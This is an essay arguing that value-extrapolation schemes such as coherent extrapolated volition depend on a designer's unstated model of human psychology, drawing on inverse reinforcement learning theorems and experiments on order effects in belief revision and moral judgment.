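# The designer's model of human psychology as a hidden prior in value extrapolation

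## Predicting what a person would want on reflection

Value extrapolation means predicting what a person would want if they knew more and reflected better, and using that prediction as a goal. The idea appears mostly in the literature on very capable AI systems. Such a system could do a lot of damage by carrying out people's requests to the letter, and nobody has written down a list of correct values for it to follow instead. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm describe an extrapolation of someone's values as what those values would be under more ideal circumstances, such as full information. They place it among what philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value.

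Muehlhauser and Helm list real advantages of extrapolation. It leaves room for moral progress, whereas a fixed list would keep values as they were when programmed. It might also resolve contradictions within a person's values, and people whose disputes rest on factual mistakes might come to agree. But Muehlhauser and Helm leave open which extrapolation algorithm to use and why, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Nobody can observe a person's reflection before it happens, so a system has to work from some theory of how minds change, and its designers supply that theory or at least shape it.

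### Fred and the diamond

The usual example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was.

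This is a prediction, though it hardly feels like one. As Yudkowsky points out, a Fred who knew the diamond's location would be so similar to the real Fred that we skip the extrapolation and just say that Fred wants box B. The prediction assumes that Fred will believe the news when he hears it and will still want the diamond. Knowing where the diamond is would not settle what Fred wants if he were more stubborn. Yudkowsky describes such a Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

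Suppose the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like, and Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. To answer it, he would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Different possible Freds would emerge from those years and write different programs, and the present Fred might not recognize any of them. Yudkowsky still thinks that today's Fred has relevant wishes. Fred may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in them. Some extrapolations are a single step that nobody would dispute, while others are enormous, and the larger the extrapolation, the more it depends on the theory of Fred's mind.

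### The 2004 formula

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is for a system to act on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity. (People often use the term for one person's idealized wishes too, according to the entry on the forum LessWrong.) In what he calls poetic terms, CEV is what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", if we "were more the people we wished we were" and if we "had grown up farther together". The system acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". People's own wishes also determine how the system extrapolates and interprets them, so CEV can rewrite itself.

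Each of the opening clauses calls for a prediction, and some of these predictions are much harder than others. For "knew more", as in the diamond case, the system predicts how a person's wishes would change if they learned something true. For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. He stretches the phrase to include thinking smarter, and admits that the stretch is arbitrary.

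"Were more the people we wished we were" is harder. The system has to predict which of their own traits people would change and what they would want afterward. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve but would be horrified at that wish if he hated Steve less. "Had grown up farther together" means the system must also predict how people would influence one another over the years, because Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. He suspects that social interaction is intractable for real-world prediction, though no more so than a single person's volition. Muehlhauser and Helm single out this clause as "especially vulnerable" but give no reason. One plausible reason is that what a group comes to believe depends on who talks to whom, which the formula does not specify.

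Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference held by 60%.

Yudkowsky judges how far to trust an extrapolation using quantities he describes as ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable or divergent the extrapolated wishes are. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on things nobody can compute, your volition about the banana has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need extended education and argument before it became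 obvious in retrospect. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

High readings are supposed to make the system cautious. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our remote future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. On Yudkowsky's view, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young system should suspend itself or call a programmer rather than guess.

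These are sensible precautions against uncertainty that the system can detect. They do less against a mistaken theory of mind, because the system computes its readings from the theory's own predictions. If the theory predicts that every Fred believes whatever he is told, the system will find no muddle in the stubborn Fred. Short-distance extrapolation is a partial exception, since someone can explain the wish to the real Fred and see whether he agrees. Yudkowsky advises humans who want to help their friends never to extrapolate further than that, but CEV does.

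### Where the psychological model enters

Yudkowsky writes that a person's volition can't be observed directly. Somebody first has to define what he calls a "dynamic", a procedure that takes knowledge about the person, perhaps a full readout of their brain, and returns an account of what they would want. Calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred's volition doesn't guarantee that its output reflects what Fred would want. Someone could give that name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

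When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The model approximates an ideal set of upgrades to the actual person: inserting new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. He said the key is to set up the underlying question so that approximating the answer becomes "a question of simple fact".

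That seems right, with a condition attached. Once someone has settled what the year of thinking consists of, there is a fact about what Fred would conclude at the end of it, or at least a range of likely conclusions (Yudkowsky expects a range). The settling is a separate job. It helps to write the procedure with its inputs apart:

output = E(data about the person; idealization; psychological model)

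E is the whole extrapolation procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic. In the diamond case, the data are that Fred wants the diamond and believes it is in box A, and the idealization is that he learns the truth. The psychological model is the assumption that Fred would then give up his old belief but still want the diamond.

Even with complete data about a person, someone has to fill in whatever remains open in the idealization and the psychological model. A hidden prior is an assumption made in doing so that affects the output, that data about the person do not settle, and that nobody has stated as a value choice. A builder who says "we count what Fred thinks when he is rested, because we believe that is the right standard" is also making an assumption, but people can see it and argue with it.

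In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing the evidence. Enough evidence usually outweighs a prior, but it may not here, because the data describe Fred as he is, while the output concerns a hypothetical Fred. A perfect brain scan might reveal a great deal about how he would respond to a year alone or a year among friends, but it could not determine which year should count. Builders who have only his behavior to go on are worse off, since behavior alone does not determine what a person values. Yudkowsky writes that even if the programmers are nice people and ground the AI in all of humanity, "the choice of grounding mechanism makes a difference".

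Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry about AI systems meant to help people live well. In *Positive Alignment*, they warn that such a system can become paternalistic if it includes "hidden normative beliefs" and nudges users toward a limited set of values. They want users and communities to decide which goals the system pursues. That would only partly help, because a user can authorize a system to serve her higher-order goals without seeing its assumptions about how she would arrive at them.

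### What Mara would decide

Suppose a woman named Mara eats meat. She cares about animal suffering, but also about her family's traditions, which include eating meat. A system meant to serve her considered values must predict whether she would give up meat on reflection.

The procedure needs some *predictive assumptions* about what would happen to Mara under stated conditions, such as that an afternoon at a slaughterhouse would still trouble her a month later. Observation could in principle show that this is false, by taking her there and asking her a month later. The procedure also needs *normative assumptions* about which changes, motives or conditions should count. If the visit does still trouble her, watching her for longer will not settle whether the procedure should treat her distress as something she has learned about meat or as the mark of a bad afternoon.

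In practice the two are mixed together, as in Muehlhauser and Helm's suggestion for getting started. They draw on neuroscience that finds more than one valuation system in the brain, including a "model-based" system behind deliberate, goal-directed choice and a "model-free" one that repeats whatever worked before. They suggest that a person's true values may lie in the model-based system, and that choices become inconsistent when the other system overrides it. The existence of competing systems is a predictive claim that experiments bear on, but the claim that the deliberate system holds the person's real values is of a different kind. They support it by saying that we would not reflectively endorse the "blind" and "stupid" system, which is itself a prediction about reflection. If Mara's attachment to her family's table is partly habit, a designer using this model would discount it before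 she had begun to reflect.

### Three ways to supply the model

A designer can write down the psychological model as a theory, train it on data, or simulate the person reflecting.

Muehlhauser and Helm lean toward a written theory. They call on philosophers and mathematicians to develop extrapolation algorithms from the literature on reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has adjusted particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. For Mara, such a theory might include a rule that a habit loses its force once she has examined it. A considerable merit of such a rule is that anyone can read it and object to it, but it is hard to write enough rules to cover the whole extrapolation. Yudkowsky thought that writing it all as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he assumed that the builders would teach a generally intelligent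 AI to do it.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sketches a learned simulator. He supposes that he has a very powerful prediction algorithm and uses it to build a program that answers questions. With probability 1%, the program asks Christiano for help. The rest of the time, it predicts what he would have said if he had helped. The real answers tie the predictor to what he actually says when asked, which may differ from what he would say after due consideration. To use the predictor to find the latter, he first has to define "considered judgment" formally.

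A simulator of Mara, trained on her messages and meals, would face the same gap. It might predict her Friday order very well. But if she has never spent a year thinking about meat, its data contain no such year, and its prediction of what she would want after one would depend on whatever patterns training left in it. Those patterns would act as assumptions that nobody had written down, so they would be harder to find than a bad rule in a theory. An accurate imitation can also lack the thing within a person that we hope to amplify. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay built on thought experiments about CEV, uses a Twitter imitator to raise the question of what kind of model would capture it.

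Simulated deliberation is the most literal of these approaches. It is a form of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to make such a goal precise. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a post on a personal blog, describes the proposal as a mathematical model of one human brain, placed in a specified environment where it spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI maximizes whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The computation only has to be well defined, like the number of primes below some gigantic bound, even if nobody can run it. The hope is that the AI could estimate the result. Christiano did not think this an adequate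 solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible".

The blog post argues that this approach still needs a theory of how minds change, even though the simulated person does the changing, because any simplification in the brain model becomes an assumption about ethics. For example, the blogger is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, so perhaps a good model would leave hunger out. But being able to go hungry is also part of why we sympathize with others, so perhaps the simulated person should get hungry but make no decisions while hungry. Someone also has to decide how long to run the simulation, and according to the post, people have much weaker intuitions about this than about right and wrong.

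The example matters more in Mara's case because the question is about food. A builder who removes her appetite so that she can think clearly also removes part of meat's appeal. If the builder leaves it in, Mara does some of her thinking about animals while hungry. None of this would matter much if every reasonable version of the simulated Mara reached the same conclusion. The blog post takes that possibility seriously, comparing the right answer to a beacon that any traveler would notice given enough time, but judges it too uncertain to bet the future on. Both the beacon idea and the judgment against relying on it are guesses about where centuries of simulated thought would lead.

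## Why behavior alone cannot reveal a person's values

A designer who doesn't want to rely on centuries of simulated thought could instead try to infer Mara's values from her behavior, such as the thousands of meals she has eaten. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation to represent what the person wants. This inference requires a theory of how wants lead to actions. Most methods assume either that people do whatever best serves their wants or that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they make random slips but take better actions more often than worse ones.

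People's mistakes are often systematic. Mara may underestimate how much the Sunday roast will tempt her every week. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a program could learn a person's wants and mistakes together, without assuming the person is nearly rational. They proved that it cannot do so from behavior alone, however much behavior it observes.

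### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The *planner*, p, is the function that turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all the person's biases as well as their competence. The result is a *policy*, π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the generous assumption that the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore already predict everything the person will do. The remaining problem is to split π into the planner p and the reward function R.

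For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Inferring R from π alone is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name the first, when any answer works given a suitable second number.

Suppose Mara eats meat at her family's table every Sunday and orders it on most weekdays. Her meals fit two explanations equally well. She may value tradition and act on it, or she may value animals but be weak-willed and give in whenever meat is in front of her.

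More data about Mara's choices wouldn't settle what she values. Suppose she eats meat at the table but picks the vegetable dish whenever she has to order a week ahead. That looks like weakness of will, since she acts on her concern for animals when the roast is far away. But a reward function can also give high scores to both meat at the table and vegetables on an order form, and then she is acting on her values both times. Most of us would find this explanation strained because of our view about what people plausibly want, and we didn't get that view from her meals.

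Researchers already knew that a person's behavior in one environment is compatible with many reward functions, and that observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments narrows them down. More environments don't narrow them down here, because the planner is unknown and our assumptions about it can be adjusted to fit any new behavior.

*Regret* is how much value a policy loses compared with the best one available. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever policy a system follows on Mara's behalf, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that her behavior cannot rule out.

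### Why simplicity does not help

The natural reply is that a planner that ignores its input is a cheat, and that the observer should prefer simple explanations. A preference for simplicity does rescue many other kinds of learning from results like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the thing in question. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

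- The indifferent planner with zero reward. Mara wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her usual meals regardless.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Mara in fact does and 0 for everything else. She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with that reward function reversed. Mara hates every meal she eats, and chooses it for that reason.

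All three are about as simple as an explanation of Mara can be. For any explanation (p, R) that fits her, running p on R gives π with hardly any extra code, so the explanation cannot be much simpler than π. A few lines of code can also turn π into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them is much more complex than π.

A sensible explanation has to specify where Mara goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. To describe a person's anchoring properly, one would have to say how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this makes the sensible explanation more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the sensible explanation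 is the single character 0.

For any sensible pair (p, R), there is a pair (−p, −R) in which the person wants the opposite and is wrong about how to get it in a way that exactly cancels the reversal, so the behavior is identical. The second pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the code, so even if the true account of Mara were very simple, an account in which she wants the reverse of everything she values would be nearly as simple.

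Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about the planner or the reward function, and that it cannot get these from observation. For example, a designer could assume that people mostly manage to do what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it already favors the Mara who values tradition.

### Early attempts to learn the biases

Researchers had tried to infer the preferences of biased people before the theorem. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) listed possible failings and had a program infer which ones a person had. These included false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward at delay d is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the person's impatience. Someone who discounts this way can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the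 $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

In the paper's main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets three times, ending up at a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A program that included hyperbolic discounting put the probability that the person prefers the cafe at 0.59. A program without it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The same three choices therefore supported opposite conclusions, depending on which biases the designers had allowed for. The first program's probability also rose when the designers assumed in advance that very noisy choices were less likely.

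Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer rewards without listing the possible biases in advance. They trained a neural network to serve as the planner and tested it on simulated people with various biases who moved around small grids in search of rewards. They scored each method by the share of the available reward a system would collect if it acted on the inferred reward function. Assuming perfect rationality earned 67% on average, and assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 80%. Learning the planner earned about 86% when the network started out as a model of a rational person, and 90% when it first trained on tasks where the reward was known.

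Without the rational starting point, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behavior best. For a perfectly rational simulated person, it predicted 72% of the moves correctly on new grids, compared with 64% for the next best method. It also scored the same 2.6% for every kind of simulated person, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on whose behavior it was given, roughly as one would expect from something close to the indifferent planner. A builder who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted.

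Shah and colleagues used only simulations, and some of their losses came from neural networks that planned badly. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planner reached 98%, while the learned planners stayed below 90%. Those losses reflect the limits of 2019 technology, but better networks would still need a starting assumption, because the theorem applies to any learner.

Training on tasks with known rewards is the more promising approach, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends it by training a model to predict rewards directly from behavior. To use this approach for Mara, someone must already know what she really wants in some cases. Whoever labels those cases has to decide whether last Sunday's roast was a lapse.

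### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a lot depends on whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred values. This is disputed, but the size of the model's error clearly matters. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that wrongly treating a biased person as merely noisy did much more damage than any difference between one bias and another.

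Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they first prove a discouraging result. When actions vary continuously, one can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person is rather contrived, because their biases occur at exactly the actions the observer recorded. A condition called log-concavity rules out such cases. Under it, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the human model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but many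 natural biases satisfied it.

Hong and colleagues also tested ten volunteers in a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers made their model of the pilot more human, their estimate of what the pilots wanted steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in what the pilots wanted was the horizontal position of the pad. The experiment took for granted that they didn't want to crash. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that the data single out one true reward function, so their bound applies only after someone has settled the kind of disagreement we have about Mara.

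Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions, because that distance is small between a very weak preference and its exact opposite. They use a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate (how quickly rewards lose value with delay), the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At 0.5, two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same holds for mistakes about how the environment responds to actions.

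This happens because some changes to a reward function cancel out. Suppose Mara gets a large bonus for arriving somewhere and a matching penalty when she leaves, adjusted for her discount rate. The two balance over time, so her behavior stays the same. At a slightly different discount rate they don't fully cancel, and since the bonus can be as large as one likes, the remainder can outweigh everything else she wants. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Errors about how noisy a person's choices are don't have this effect.

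Skalse and Abate show that a guarantee fails in the worst case, but they don't show that large errors are common. They suggest that designers might avoid the problem by ruling out the troublesome reward functions in advance, provided the true one isn't among them, but this would require the designers to make another assumption.

Hong and colleagues' average case is probably the relevant one for a program that recommends restaurants. Value extrapolation is closer to the worst case, because the system acts on its conclusions in conditions unlike those in which it observed the person. Hong and colleagues concede that they cannot bound how badly a system will do without knowing where it will apply an inferred reward function, since some environments amplify small errors.

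Work from 2026 describes the same problem more specifically. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a close relative of the greedy planner, in which scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits their behavior perfectly. Reward functions that fit equally well can predict different behavior in new conditions, although some predictions are the same under all of them. Values are harder to infer when the person is still learning. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the behavior of someone who is gradually learning to act well may reveal only their favorite action in each situation, not how they would rank the others.

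Chatbot developers face a similar problem, since they commonly train their models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing one option over another as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a default pull toward one option. For any proposed values, some η makes them fit the observed choices, by the same argument as the one-line proof. Xing shows that collecting more choices or using a larger model would not fix this. If Mara picks the lentils half the time, she may be indifferent, or she may care a great deal about a difference she isn't paying attention to.

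Evidence other than choices, such as response times, might help to separate these. Xing analyzed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people said which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, whereas one could infer almost nothing about the size of the gap from a single choice. Judging angles is very different from making ethical judgments, however, and someone would still have to decide what it means when Mara hesitates over a menu.

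### Agreement and structure

People often judge each other irrational, and they often agree on who is. Evans and colleagues split 120 people into two groups and asked each group to explain a different path through the streets. One group had already seen evidence that a person liked the vegetarian cafe, and then saw that person set out toward it but end up eating donuts. The explanation they rated highest was that the person had given in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. If so, builders might be able to identify a small set of these assumptions and learn the rest from data.

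I expect this to work best where the person's goal is obvious, as with the pilots. Armstrong and Mindermann list cases where people disagree. American and Indian respondents gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and in experiments on a well-known gambling puzzle, people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A vegetarian friend and a traditional uncle would probably disagree about which of Mara's meals was the lapse. If all the builders agreed with the friend, they might not notice that they had assumed anything.

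Another reply is that a person's values are connected. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, without knowing how the cousin behaves around scorpions. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it. On this view, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus its effect on other things the person cares about. If Mara values the roast mainly because it brings her family together, a system could predict that she will care less about it once she learns that they would come for lentils too.

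This is useful for extrapolation, and it makes some explanations of a person look far-fetched. De Font-Reaulx also cites evidence from neuroscience that brains compute expected values, which would count against the indifferent planner. But he offers his proposal as a way to predict values a person has never had occasion to show, which is a different problem. The proposal also relies on an assumption about the planner, that people mostly pursue what they value by sensible means. Both accounts of Mara pass the test, since a weak-willed lover of animals can have perfectly coherent values, so we need more than this test to choose between her conflicting motives.

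### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that Mara has no real values, or that nobody can predict what she would decide on reflection. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the observer knows what she does in every situation, and a situation can include her entire history. The observer could therefore look up what she would say and eat after a year of reading and talking about animals, without knowing whether her behavior on earlier Sundays showed love of tradition or weakness of will.

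The same ambiguity returns when someone treats the outcome of Mara's year of reflection as her values. If she gives up meat, she may have worked out what she cares about, or she may still value tradition and have been worn down by a year of grim reading. Her behavior fits both explanations, so a designer who accepts one of them is relying on a normative assumption.

No real observer has the complete policy, though. Builders don't know what Mara would do after a year of reflection, so they have to predict it from the behavior they have observed. The theorem assumes perfect prediction, so it doesn't show how hard this is. It therefore shows that some part of the psychological model must be normative, but not how large that part is. The rest of the model consists of forecasts about how people change their minds, which builders could check against people who have actually deliberated.

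## The order in which considerations are met

Any forecast of how Mara would change her mind has to put her experiences in some order, since she can't visit a slaughterhouse and hear her grandmother explain the Sunday roast at the same time. The order would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian, who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. But in the simulations in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, someone who gives too little weight to their earlier beliefs leans toward whatever came last.

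Real people often show order effects, giving more weight to early information (a *primacy effect*) or to late information (a *recency effect*). *Learning about causal relations that change over time* mentions a well-known example of primacy: people tend to think better of someone when a description lists good traits before bad ones than when it lists the bad ones first. If Mara is like this, whoever writes the schedule for her reflection influences its result, even if everything on the schedule is true.

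### How a sequence becomes a verdict

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out an influential account of these effects, the belief-adjustment model, in 1992. A person starts with a belief, which serves as an anchor, and adjusts it as each piece of evidence arrives. In the notation of *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, put into words, the rule is:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

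The reference point can be a neutral zero, where the person asks whether the evidence counts for or against a claim, or their current belief, where they ask how far the evidence is from what they already think.

Let s be Mara's position on meat, where +1 means she is sure she should give it up and −1 means she is sure she should keep eating it. She starts at 0. If the reference point is her current position, the rule becomes:

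s ← (1 − w)s + w·c

Here c is the consideration she has just met, and w is how far it actually moves her. Animal suffering has c = +1 and her family's tradition has c = −1, so the two are equally strong. With w = 0.4 throughout, suffering first takes her to 0.4, and tradition then takes her to 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.16. But she may pay less attention as she goes on, so that tradition gets a weight of only 0.2.

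| Order | Second item has w = 0.4 | Second item has w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering, then tradition | −0.16 (keeps eating meat) | +0.12 (gives it up) |
| Tradition, then suffering | +0.16 (gives it up) | −0.12 (keeps eating meat) |

Mara starts from the same point and meets the same two considerations in all four cases. She sides with the one she met last under equal weights, and with the one she met first under the lower second weight. Changing either the order or the updating rule can therefore reverse her answer.

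The order stops mattering only if the second weight is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, because both items then influence her final view equally. A designer could give her exactly that weight, or make her a Bayesian. This idealization is defensible, but it makes the normative assumption that the verdict that counts is the one Mara would reach if order could not sway her. It also takes care to get right. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes people who begin with several possible priors, drop some after the first piece of news, and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. They show a primacy effect because they never reconsider the priors they dropped.

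Hogarth and Einhorn also built in a contrast effect, which Ibrahim and Shehata describe in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (1993). When someone believes something more strongly, negative information lowers the belief more and positive information raises it less. On a scale from 0 to 1, favorable evidence closes some share of the remaining gap to 1, and unfavorable evidence removes some share of the belief. With a share of 0.4, Mara's two considerations again give −0.16 and +0.16 once converted to her scale.

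But suppose she meets two arguments against meat, a strong one (c = 1) and a weaker one (c = 0.5). Under the earlier rule with w = 0.4, she ends at 0.44 if the strong argument comes first and at 0.52 if it comes last. Under the contrast version, each argument multiplies her remaining doubt by some fraction, so she ends at the same point in either order. This version therefore predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

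The prediction for mixed evidence has held up fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, which grew as the conflicting items differed more in value. Training meant to help participants understand the task did not remove it. In the three experiments of *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues shown one after the other, and learned the right answer each time. Order effects persisted despite this feedback, and the results generally fit the model.

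According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, some studies find that the first of two persuasive opinions has more influence, while others find that the last does, and it isn't clear why. Hogarth and Einhorn argue that it depends on the task. People who revise their judgment after every item tend to give later items more weight (recency), while people who judge a short, simple series only at the end tend to give earlier items more weight (primacy).

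### From two items to a year

Mara's reflection would involve thousands of items. Suppose a designer estimates w = 0.4 from short experiments and runs the first rule over a year of her reading. Each new item cuts the influence of everything before it by 40%, so the last five items account for 92% of her verdict. Repeating the same considerations doesn't fix this. If she keeps alternating between suffering and tradition, her verdict ends up swinging between +0.25 and −0.25 and depends on when the designer stops the simulation.

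Hardly anyone would accept this as a picture of careful thought. In a more believable model, she would become less sensitive to new items as she goes on, which would give early items the advantage. Hogarth and Einhorn expected something like this in long series. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, simulated a different model, in which a person compares each new option with their current favorite. It produced a sizable primacy effect only when the series was fairly short or the person was very inclined to stick with the favorite. These two respectable models differ on whether the start of a long series matters much, so a designer who picks one is deciding how much Mara's first month of reflection will count.

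### Experiments on moral philosophers

The experiments on moral dilemmas are closer to Mara's problem than the task of guessing whether a plane is hostile, which has a right answer. The standard dilemmas involve a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it by pushing a person into its path.

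Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave dilemmas of this kind in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. People who see Push first tend to condemn pushing and then also condemn flipping the switch, whereas people who see Switch first tend to approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing.

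The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push before Switch. When the researchers also ordered a second pair of dilemmas to influence answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among people with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that some philosophers first reached a verdict under the influence of order and then chose a principle to justify it.

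This weakened what philosophers call the expertise defense, the reply that training makes professional judgments more reliable. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that this reply had been available because earlier experiments tested laypeople almost exclusively. Some wondered whether the philosophers had thought hard enough, or had firm opinions about these cases at all.

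To find out, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, and the other was either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

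The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on either side of the neutral point of 4. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. So for at least about a fifth of participants, whether they treated the cases alike depended on the order.

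Expertise didn't measurably reduce these effects. Philosophers showed slightly smaller order effects than other academics, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected than the others. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second, while among the remaining philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into it because they made many such comparisons.

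Participants instructed to reflect took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma compared with 49, and were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% compared with 54%). But they were just as sensitive to order.

The result about principles did not replicate. In the later study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference well within chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point to differences between the studies, such as the extra dilemmas about disasters that participants now answered before the question about principles. For now, the evidence that order affects judgments about cases is much better than the evidence that it affects the principles people hold.

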